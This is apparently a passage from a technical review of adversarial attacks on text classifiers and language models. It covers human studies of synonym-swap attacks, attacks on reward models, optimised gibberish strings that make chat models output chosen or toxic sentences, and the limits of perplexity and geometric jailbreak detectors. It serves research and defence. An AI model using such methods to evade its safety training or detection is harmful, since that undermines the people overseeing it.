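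Jin and colleagues found that readers rated TextFooler's sentences nearly as grammatical as the originals, but later studies were less favourable. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) mixed 100 movie-review sentences with versions altered by TextFooler and asked ten people to judge each one. The judges correctly identified the altered sentences 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

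*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts, using nine attacks and three datasets. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals. If half the texts were attacked, a reader with those rates would be right about 69% of the time, almost exactly the figure from Morris and colleagues. When told how many words had changed, participants identified about half of them.

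Yes-or-no answers don't show how unsure readers are. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras collected ratings for 3,015 movie-review sentences on a scale from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). The originals averaged 2.05 and the attacked sentences 2.42. Readers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the attacked sentences, but also to 17% of the originals. Of 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 received the same score from all three.

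TextFooler's sentences averaged 2.24 for suspicion, not clearly different statistically from the originals. TextFooler was also the most damaging of the four attacks, cutting BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 16.0%. BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, did less damage but drew more suspicion, at 2.68. If attacks worked by leaving natural text, one might expect the more damaging attack to look more suspicious. The ranking is uncertain, though, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found TextFooler more suspicious than BAE, and Tonni and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

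These studies may overstate how much people notice in everyday reading, because participants knew that a program had changed some of the texts. They also measure something different from similarity to the original. When Tonni and colleagues compared the suspicion ratings with eleven standard similarity scores, the strongest correlation was −0.14.

A text can also look natural after its meaning has changed. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators labelled the sentiment of 100 successfully attacked examples before and after a synonym swap. The label stayed the same in 71% of them, compared with 85% for the original sentences. Part of the loss therefore comes from inexact synonyms or disagreement between annotators, and the search adds another 14 points. For five of the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues studied, people were likely to mislabel more than a quarter of the results. If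 the meaning has changed, a changed label may be correct, in which case the text is no longer an adversarial example.

### Tightening the constraints

When Morris and colleagues used human judgements to set stricter limits on word similarity, sentence similarity and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Before the change, 38% of the altered texts had new grammatical errors, according to *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, a documentation page for TextAttack, a software library for such attacks.

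Even the stricter limits let some bad text through. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that the grammar checker used by Morris and colleagues misses wrong verb forms, which the adjusted attack often produced. It concludes that the basic problem is the word swaps themselves, and that no filter applied afterwards can fully fix it.

The 70-point fall is the best evidence for the conjecture from fluent attacks, because most of TextFooler's earlier successes depended on changes that readers would reject. But a stricter filter also leaves the attacker with fewer candidates, so it would find fewer errors even if they were just as common in natural text as outside it. Removing the same share of candidates at random would show how much of the fall comes from naturalness.

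Tonni and colleagues tried a gentler constraint, training a model to predict the suspicion ratings and having TextFooler reject any version that scored above 2.5. This lowered the scores of 42 of the 61 attacked sentences that had exceeded the limit. People preferred the new version to the old one in 18 of the 23 cases tested, and average suspicion fell from 2.61 to 2.26. The sample is small and the predictions were only moderately accurate, but some of the most awkward attacks evidently had smoother alternatives that the original search was not designed to look for.

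### Fluent swaps against scoring models

Newer models are also vulnerable to word swaps that fit the context. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested three kinds of text-scoring model. A retriever finds passages relevant to a query, a reranker reorders those passages, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers during training. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. This avoids some of the trouble with labels, because the edited text is compared with a better one.

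One attack chooses replacements using the scoring model's gradients, as HotFlip does. The other uses a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. This second attack needs only the scoring model's outputs. Both attacks keep the 16 best versions of the text at each step and try 16 changes to each, for up to 512 steps. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps for models without adversarial training.

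| Model | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) |
| Reward model | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |

Limiting the attacker to plausible words slowed the attack on the retriever and reranker but barely reduced its success rate. The same limit roughly halved the number of steps needed against the reward model, perhaps because that model gives garbled answers lower scores, so fluent edits make faster progress. Combining four kinds of adversarial training made the reward model harder to attack, but masked-language-model swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time, in an average of 83.1 steps.

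Tamber and colleagues describe the resulting texts as much more readable than those from gradient-guided swaps, which tend to be nonsensical, but they support this with examples and do not measure readability. Dozens of individually plausible swaps can still add up to a strange passage. They can also make an irrelevant passage relevant or a poor answer better, and the attack has no rule against this. The experiment shows that an attack can have a high success rate without producing gibberish, but not how many of the successful texts a person would judge both natural and undeserving of their score.

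### Two embeddings that disagree

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) explains paraphrase attacks without appealing to a data manifold. An attacker usually uses a second model, the proxy, to check that the paraphrase means the same as the original. The attack works if the paraphrase moves the proxy's embedding only a little but moves the target model's embedding across the decision boundary.

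Text has no arbitrarily small changes, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use a smooth approximation around one text $x$. A vector $u$ describes a paraphrase, with $u = 0$ for the original. Matrices $J_M$ and $J_P$ give the rates at which the target and proxy embeddings change with $u$. For small changes, the squared distances moved are $u^T A u$ in the target and $u^T B u$ in the proxy, where $A = J_M^T J_M$ and $B = J_P^T J_P$. The central quantity is the largest ratio between them:

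$$\lambda^*(x) = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^T A u}{u^T B u}.$$

This is the largest generalised eigenvalue of $A$ and $B$, meaning the largest $\lambda$ for which $Au = \lambda Bu$ has a nonzero solution. An attacker who may move the proxy embedding by at most $\eta$ can move the target embedding by up to $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose paraphrases vary only in formality, $u_1$, and length, $u_2$. One unit of formality moves both embeddings by 1. One unit of length moves the proxy by 0.5 and the target by 2, at right angles to the movement for formality. Then

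$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The ratio is 1 for formality and $4/0.25 = 16$ for length, so $\lambda^* = 16$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a change in formality moves the target by at most 0.1, while a change in length can move it by 0.4. If the original is 0.3 from the decision boundary, a paraphrase can cross the boundary when it lies in the direction of length, but not when it lies in the direction of formality.

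The direction of the boundary therefore matters as well as $\lambda^*$. Let $\gamma$ be the distance to the boundary and $w$ the unit vector at right angles to it. In the approximation, a flip is possible exactly when

$$\eta \sqrt{\Sigma_w} > \gamma, \qquad \Sigma_w = w^T J_M B^{-1} J_M^T w \leq \lambda^*.$$

Doubling every target embedding would quadruple $\lambda^*$ without making the classifier easier to fool, because $\gamma$ would double too. The ratio $\gamma/\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$ avoids this problem. It is the smallest $\eta$ at which the approximation predicts a flip.

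Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial sentences, using about 190 sentences that it labelled correctly. The ratio ranked sentences well by vulnerability. It put a sentence that a generated paraphrase could flip within a typical budget ahead of one that could not be flipped 91% of the time. However, it underestimated the actual budget for every sentence. At the largest budgets, the approximation predicted flips for about 97% of sentences, but the generated paraphrases flipped only about 39%. Part of that gap is due to the small number of paraphrases, typically 35 per sentence.

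The theory applies equally to paraphrases people would write and ones they would not. It is also compatible with the off-manifold conjecture, since the target model might stretch most in directions where natural texts vary little and training has not constrained the model. Measuring where FinBERT's flipped paraphrases lie would help decide between these possibilities.

A large $\lambda^*$ also doesn't show which model is at fault. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) argues that the flaw may be in the model that checks whether a change is valid. For example, if a proxy placed "profits rose" close to "profits fell", $\lambda^*$ could be large even though a sentiment classifier should separate the two.

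### Ordinary errors found by search

Defenders of the conjecture can reply that successful fluent attacks are ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes every imperfect classifier makes on new natural texts. Experiments on images of letters, where the manifold is known, support this reading for errors on the manifold.

A calculation makes the reply plausible for text. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the natural rewordings of a review, and an attacker tries 300 of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Real errors cluster, so the true figure could be much lower for many reviews. Still, an attack using only natural rewordings can succeed nearly every time against a classifier that labels about 99% of them correctly.

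If the reply is right, more accurate classifiers should also be harder to fool with natural text. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their three sentence classifiers and in 80 classifiers of handwritten digits. But Tamber and colleagues tested three strong reward models of the same family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found that the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust to attack, so general improvement in a model does not reliably remove the errors that a search can find.

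Nguyen and Luu's results for BERT-Attack suggest that some fluent texts may also be off the manifold in the classifier's internal representation, even if readers see nothing odd. The human studies and the distance measurements therefore don't directly contradict each other. A fairer test would apply both to the same texts, using only those whose meaning survived the attack.

If a successful fluent attack exploits an ordinary error, defenders of the conjecture have to concede that adversarial text can stay on the data manifold. The conjecture then covers only some attacks, and they have to say how many. If they count only unnatural successes as adversarial, they make the conjecture true by definition, as Meng and Chen did. The concession also weakens the forced-choice part of the explanation. A natural review with a clear sentiment has a correct label and the classifier has chosen the wrong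 one, so an option to reject unnatural inputs would not help.

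## Meaningless token strings that steer language models

The clearest candidates for off-manifold text are strings that nobody would write. An automated search can find short strings of tokens that look like gibberish but make a language model produce a sentence chosen in advance. It is not obvious why a model responds to these strings so predictably, or whether a simple test can distinguish them from ordinary user prompts.

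For any sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and it has no separate output for marking an input as meaningless. A chat model can still decline in words. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) reports that models given completely random tokens typically reply that the question makes no sense. The strings found by search do not trigger this reply.

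### Gibberish against a plain request

Cherepanova and Zou took 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic sentences. For each one, they searched for a 20-token string that would make a chat model write it. The models, all from 2023, were LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, each in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. An attempt counted as a success only if the output contained the exact target sentence.

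The search succeeded for 40% of Wikipedia sentences with the smaller LLaMA 2 and 66% with the smaller Vicuna. For emails, the success rates were 20% and 35%. Short targets were much easier to produce than long ones, and the success rate fell below 3% when the target was itself a random string. A meaningless input can therefore produce a chosen output, but mostly when that output is text that is already likely under the model.

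To compare the strings with natural prompts, Cherepanova and Zou measured how strongly each prompt $p$ pushed the model towards the target $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid p, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss $L$ means the model gives the target a higher probability. The natural prompt was "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. Each cell below gives the loss for the gibberish prompt, then for the natural one.

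| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.60 / 1.90 | 0.82 / 1.92 | 1.02 / 2.30 | 0.48 / 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.53 / 1.57 | 0.83 / 1.59 | 1.19 / 1.68 | 0.45 / 2.19 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.68 / 0.26 | 0.17 / 0.15 |

For LLaMA 2, gibberish worked better than the natural prompt. A loss of 0.60 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.60}$, or 55%, for each token of the target, while a loss of 1.90 corresponds to 15%. For Vicuna, the natural prompt worked better in seven of the eight comparisons across both model sizes, including a near-tie on toxic sentences for the larger model.

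The comparison favored the gibberish, which a search had tuned to each target, over the untuned natural prompt. A chat model that opens with a pleasantry before repeating the sentence would also get a high loss, even though it does what the user asked. The LLaMA 2 results show that gibberish can outperform one sensible wording, but a search among natural prompts might find a better wording.

Toxic sentences were easier to produce than Wikipedia sentences in all four models, although the developers had trained the models to avoid such output. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that this training does not carry over to out-of-distribution prompts. That would support the premise that training constrains a model only on natural text. However, the toxic and Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity of the four groups, which could itself have made them easier to produce.

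In another of their experiments, training that was not about gibberish partly carried over to gibberish prompts. They tested a version of LLaMA 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Gibberish prompts still got this model to produce 36% of 60 sentences about the books, compared with 66% for the original model.

### Rare tokens and learned associations

Gibberish prompts are about as improbable as random strings. On a logarithmic scale, their average perplexity under LLaMA 2 7B was 11.73, compared with 11.56 for random strings and 4.10 for natural prompts. If distance from natural text were enough to steer a model, random strings would steer it too, so the search that produces gibberish prompts must be finding something more specific.

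Some of the tokens in these strings are associated with the target text. Strings aimed at Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and strings aimed at headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target itself. Each token was also somewhat more predictable from the one before it than in a random string, though less so than in natural text. The strings therefore exploit what the model learned from natural text, even though they combine tokens in ways that natural text does not.

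The effect is fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful strings, and deleting the punctuation broke 97% of those for LLaMA 2. This fits the conjecture that such strings lie in a region that training never smoothed, and it gives defenders an easy way to disrupt them.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied strings with a different purpose. Each string was meant to replace a natural prompt and produce much the same continuation from the model. They used 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model they trained on children's stories, with whole words as tokens.

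Researchers removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. One token usually had far more influence than the rest. It was most often a punctuation mark, although nouns were the most common type of token overall. Natural prompts showed the same pattern.

The difference was that most tokens in the optimised strings were rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts. In ordinary language a few words are extremely frequent and most are rare, a regular pattern known as Zipf's law. The optimised strings had too few very frequent tokens to fit this pattern. On a scale where 1 means all tokens are equally common, they scored 0.93 for Pythia 1.4B, compared with 0.80 for the natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model may have had too little training on the rare tokens, which would give a search more to exploit.

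Models also represent these strings differently from natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on a small number of the model's internal values. The classifiers distinguished optimised strings from natural prompts with high accuracy, but the same method did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from one another. In models trained to follow instructions, the representations of an optimised string and its natural counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle ones and converged sharply in the last few.

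An optimised string can thus be far from natural text in the middle of the network and still end near the same output as a natural prompt. A detector that examines only the final layers could miss it. Erasing the internal values that most distinguish the strings disrupted natural prompts about as much as the strings themselves, although Melamed and colleagues had also expected the strings to be more vulnerable. The model therefore does not seem to process the strings through a separate, more easily disrupted mechanism.

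### Calculating perplexity

Perplexity needs no access to the protected model, only a language model that assigns probabilities. For a text of $t$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

which equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a model reads "The film was very good." as six tokens, counting the full stop, and gives them these probabilities:

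| Token | The | film | was | very | good | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented for the example. Their product is $10^{-6}$, so the perplexity is $(10^{-6})^{-1/6} = 10$. If a stray token with probability 0.0000002 replaces "good" and the other five probabilities stay the same, the product falls to $10^{-12}$ and the perplexity rises tenfold, to 100.

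In real models too, perplexity rises with unusual wording, whether or not anything is wrong with the text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 136.60 for "This film is good." Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237.38, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,044.97.

Averaging also makes the score depend on length. If a request $r$ has $t_r$ tokens and an added string $s$ has $t_s$, and the request does little to make the string more predictable, then

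$$\log \text{PPL}(r+s) \approx \frac{t_r \log \text{PPL}(r) + t_s \log \text{PPL}(s)}{t_r + t_s}.$$

If a 20-token string with a perplexity of 100,000 follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 60, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 2,450. If the request has the same perplexity but is 180 tokens long, the prompt's perplexity is only about 126, which is lower than GPT-2's perplexity on "This film is good". A filter can avoid this dilution by scoring short windows of text and flagging the prompt if any window is too improbable.

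### What a perplexity filter catches and what it costs

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on prompts that joined a harmful request to an optimised string. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among harmful requests in plain language, so none of those requests would trigger a filter by itself. Across five chat models, at most 1% of the optimised prompts passed either filter.

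Strings that still worked were hard to find when the search also had to keep perplexity low. Jain and colleagues contrast this with images, where they would expect an attacker to achieve both aims quickly. The difficulty may reflect the search methods of 2023 more than any limit on where effective strings can lie. Fluent attacks make the filter much less effective. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

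The filters also stopped ordinary requests. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of the normal instructions in the AlpacaEval test set, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with a rate of 16% for one of the models. Jain and colleagues call it untenable to discard so many legitimate requests, and suggest using the filter to select prompts for further checks.

False alarms are a bigger problem because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains an optimised string and the filter catches every attack. Among a million prompts, it would flag 1,000 attacks and, at a false alarm rate of 6.3%, about 63,000 ordinary prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in 64 would be an attack.

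Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, studied where the false alarms come from. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of more than 1,400 prompts made by search and about 175,000 ordinary ones. After they excluded prompts that still had a placeholder instead of an optimised string, every remaining prompt made by search scored above 200, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher still. These tended to be single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English.

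Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity worked extremely well against unreadable strings, but warns that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause many false alarms. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, specialist jargon and multilingual text to these causes. Lists of names or part numbers would probably also cause false alarms, since each item is hard to predict from the one before. Users who write in languages that are scarce in the scoring model's training data would be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

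All of these are natural texts, since people write them for ordinary purposes. Their high perplexity means they are far from the texts that one model learned to predict, which are a narrower set than the texts people write. A better model would narrow this gap but not close it, because some useful text is inherently hard to predict.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by adding the prompt's length as a second feature. Each searched prompt was fairly long because it combined a complete request with an added string, while many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short. A classifier using both features caught 355 of 359 searched prompts in the test set, but none of 23 manipulative prompts written by people. Length helps only while attackers' prompts stay near the usual length, and it doesn't indicate whether the text is natural.

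### Counting dimensions around a prompt

A geometric detector asks how the points around a prompt's embedding are arranged. Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, based theirs mainly on local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which data vary near one point. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that another data point lies within distance $r$. The local intrinsic dimension is

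$$\text{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

If the data fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, then $F(r) = c\,r^d$ for some constant $c$, and the fraction equals $r \cdot c\,d\,r^{d-1} / (c\,r^d) = d$. Texts are isolated points, so the limit itself is useless for them and an estimator uses the nearest neighbours instead. Let $a_k$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour and $m$ the average distance to the closer ones. Then

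$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = \frac{m}{a_k - m}.$$

This works because points that evenly fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $a_k$ lie at an average distance of $a_k\,d/(d+1)$ from the centre, since more of the volume is near the edge in higher dimensions. Substituting this distance for $m$ gives exactly $d$. Yung and colleagues also print a version multiplied by $k$, so the ratio between two of their values is more reliable than the values themselves.

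They first tried the estimator on individual words, using each word's neighbours within the same prompt and averaging the results. This failed to separate adversarial prompts from benign ones. The estimates averaged around 10 for most sets of prompts, but the standard deviation exceeded 100 in one set and 200 in another. A word's nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles and conjunctions, which carry little information about the prompt. Removing these made the estimates much steadier but still did not separate the two groups. A single dimension estimated from all the words in a prompt together mostly tracked the prompt's length.

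In the version that worked, Yung and colleagues trained a small network to tell which of four sets of benign prompts a text came from, then represented each prompt by one vector, taken from the layer before the network's output. With these vectors, the average local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) was 19.472 for adversarial prompts and 3.509 for benign ones.

Under the estimator's formula, an estimate of 3.509 means that the closer neighbours are, on average, 78% as far away as the $k$-th one, and an estimate of 19.472 means that they are 95% as far away. A high estimate therefore means that the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, which can happen without many dimensions. For example, if a prompt is far outside a tight cluster and its neighbours are at distances from 9.5 to 10, with an average of 9.75, the estimate is $9.75/0.25 = 39$, whatever the dimension of the cluster. The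 high values for adversarial prompts may simply mean that they are far from the reference prompts.

That would still fit the off-manifold conjecture, but the network learned to sort four particular collections, so any prompt from elsewhere might land far from all of them. Yung and colleagues partly addressed this by training with two of the benign sets and testing on the other two, and the full detector was still 98.2% accurate. However, all four sets contain fairly standard questions or instructions, so source code, legal text or someone's notes would be a harder test.

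Only one of the four main adversarial sets contained optimised strings, and the other three contained readable text. The average of 19.472 therefore combines both kinds of prompt, and a detector that recognises all four sets may be responding to differences in topic, format or source.

The full detector also measures how sharply the direction changes from one word's vector to the next. In the original word vectors, this measure was 5.42 for adversarial prompts and 4.91 for benign ones, but the gap grew to at least 30% after the network processed them. Using both measures, the detector correctly classified every adversarial prompt and 98.4% of the benign ones in the main test. It also worked when every benign sentence contained a misspelled word, which would disrupt a perplexity filter. When Yung and colleagues replaced the final classifier with outlier-detection methods that need no adversarial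 examples, accuracy fell to about 91%.

The geometric method reached 99.4% in a test on nine other languages, including Swahili and Javanese, but the benign prompts all came from the four English sets. A detector that flagged everything not written in English would have done just as well. Testing the method on harmless prompts in the same nine languages would show whether it avoids the false alarms of perplexity filters.

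### Testing whether tokens form a manifold

Local dimension is easiest to interpret if the data lie on a manifold with the same dimension throughout. Robinson and colleagues found that the token embeddings of four models do not lie on such a manifold. To test this, they plotted the number of tokens within a given radius against that radius on logarithmic scales, so that the slope gives the dimension.

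A significant change of slope in either direction rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, which can have a small-scale thickness. For example, a long cable looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from far away. Doubling the radius of a small ball inside the cable multiplies the amount of cable it contains by eight, while doubling the radius of a large ball only doubles that amount. The slope can fall from 3 to 1 as the radius grows, but in a fibre bundle it should never rise, so a significant increase rejects that structure as well. Robinson and colleagues checked for increases at small and large radii separately.

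| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle, small radius | Reject fibre bundle, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one token in 1,000 failed the manifold test. In principle, that is enough to reject the manifold hypothesis, because a manifold must be regular at every point. The remaining tokens are not evidence for a manifold, since this kind of test cannot confirm the hypothesis.

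Testing so many tokens can produce false rejections by chance. Robinson and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001, at which uncorrected tests on GPT-2 would reject about 50 tokens even if all were regular. They state that their probabilities account for the number of tests. As a rough check, multiplying the smallest reported probability for each model by its number of tokens gives about 0.01 or less, so the strongest single rejections hold up. The evidence against a perfectly regular surface is therefore good, but the exact number of irregular tokens is less certain.

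The test also assumes that the manifold does not bend too sharply, because a strongly curved manifold could produce the same changes of slope. Robinson and colleagues estimated the allowed curvature by inspecting the curves for a sample of tokens. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a gently curved manifold than against a manifold of any shape.

*The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) estimated that the median local dimension in GPT-2 was about 16 for tokens containing digits and 498 for the rest. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so this variation is further evidence that the tokens do not lie on one. But the estimates depend heavily on scale. In the 2025 tests, the median for Llemma 7B was 4,096 at small radii, which is the full number of coordinates, and 11 at larger radii.

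Robinson, Dey and Sweet proposed that the tokens lie instead on a stratified space, which is a union of smooth pieces, or strata, that may have different dimensions. A simple example is a lollipop made of a two-dimensional disc and a one-dimensional stick. Where they meet, the shape does not look like a line or a surface at any magnification. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) calls such places, where the space is not smooth, singular points. The 2025 tests are compatible with a stratified space but do not establish it, since rejecting one structure leaves many others possible.

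Other researchers have kept a weaker form of the manifold hypothesis. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that, within a small enough neighbourhood, embeddings concentrate near one or a few low-dimensional manifolds. The off-manifold conjecture can still hold under this assumption, because a point's distance to a union of manifolds is its distance to the nearest one. Nguyen and Luu's defence already fitted separate manifolds.

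### From single tokens to whole texts

The results for token embeddings do not directly concern gibberish prompts. Every token in an optimised string comes from the model's vocabulary, so its starting embedding is one of the points that Robinson and colleagues studied, and no single token can be off that set. Robinson and colleagues expect less stable responses to prompts that contain irregular tokens, so such tokens might make a model easier to steer. But they are too rare to be an obvious explanation, since a random string of 20 tokens would include one only about 2% of the time. Comparing the lists of irregular tokens with the tokens in optimised strings would show whether the search favours them.

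For a sequence of tokens embedded separately, Robinson and colleagues proved that a longer context does not remove the irregularities for good. If one length happened to give a manifold, the next would not. They also gave conditions under which the irregularities reach a model's output. Let $w$ be the number of tokens in the context, $\ell$ the number of coordinates in each embedding and $d$ the dimension of a manifold large enough to contain all the tokens. An observer must collect $m$ output tokens, where

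$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \leq w.$$

For Mistral 7B, with $w = \ell = 4{,}096$ and an estimated $d$ of 48, 97 output tokens are enough. For GPT-2 and Llemma 7B, the condition holds only with the lower dimensions estimated at large radii. The theorem covers *generic* transformers, meaning almost all of them in the mathematical sense, so a particular trained model could be an exception.

These results about tokens don't establish whether whole-text embeddings, such as the vectors that TMD projects, form a manifold. Robinson and colleagues warn that a sequence of separately embedded tokens is a different object from the embedding of the entire sequence. Compressing a text into one vector can remove an irregularity. For example, the letter X is not a manifold at its crossing point, but its shadow on a horizontal line is an ordinary segment. Compression can also create irregularities by pressing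 separate pieces together.

*Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) proposes that the embeddings of language-model inputs also form a stratified space, with pieces that might correspond to subjects or levels of perplexity. If so, a detector that flags text above a single threshold for local dimension would be unreliable. It could flag harmless text on a high-dimensional piece and miss adversarial text near a low-dimensional one. The detector would have to compare each text with others of the same kind, which it couldn't do for gibberish because gibberish doesn't belong to any kind.

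## A linear classifier whose boundary tilts towards the data

A classifier can label natural inputs almost perfectly while its decision boundary passes close to nearly all of them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, explain how this happens in a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Nguyen and Luu trace the off-manifold conjecture to this paper. It deals with images, but its argument concerns directions in a vector space, so parts of it also apply to text embeddings.

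### Rare pockets and accumulated small changes

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small to see could make a network mislabel an image. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely readable left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" that are very improbable but lie close to almost every natural image.

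Tanay and Griffin illustrate this with a classifier of positive and negative numbers that mislabels every rational number and no others. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier almost never errs, yet every number has mislabelled numbers arbitrarily close to it. They object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. A linear classifier multiplies each of the $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

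$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $\eta$ the change to the image and $m$ the average size of a weight. With enough pixels, many invisible changes add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that wrong labels fill broad, continuous regions, which counts against fine pockets. They came close to the off-manifold conjecture themselves, comparing classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works on natural data and fails at improbable points.

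Tanay and Griffin reply that the score of the original image, $w \cdot x$, also grows with $n$, so the relative effect of the attack stays the same. They tested this by enlarging images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies $n$ by about 51. The attack needed nearly the same average change per pixel as before, about 0.16. This fairly tests enlargement, but enlarging an image adds no detail. If the extra pixels carried independent detail, positive and negative terms in $w \cdot x$ could largely cancel, and the attacker would gain from the added dimensions.

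Their other counterexample is harder to answer. It has two classes of images, with the right half black in one class and white in the other. The left half is random noise in both, and a linear classifier learns to ignore it. To change the label it assigns, an attacker has to turn the right half from black to white, which changes the true class as well. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

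### The tilt in two dimensions

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first, $y$, is negative for one class and positive for the other. The second, $z$, is zero for every natural input. A linear classifier whose weights point at an angle $\varphi$ from the $y$ axis uses the sign of

$$s(y,z) = y\cos\varphi + z\sin\varphi$$

as its label. The weights form a vector of length 1, so the size of $s$ is also the distance from the input to the boundary.

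For natural inputs, $z = 0$ and $s = y\cos\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is below 90°, $\cos\varphi$ is positive, so $s$ has the same sign as $y$ and rotating the boundary changes no label on natural data. But the distance to the boundary is $|y|\cos\varphi$, which shrinks towards zero as $\varphi$ approaches 90°. Two classifiers can therefore have the same accuracy on natural inputs but differ arbitrarily in how easy they are to fool.

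Real data vary at least slightly in most directions. Suppose $y$ and $z$ follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, with variances $v_y$ and $v_z$. Tilting the boundary from $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_2$ then changes this share of the labels:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_y}}\tan\varphi_2\right) - \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_y}}\tan\varphi_1\right)\right].$$

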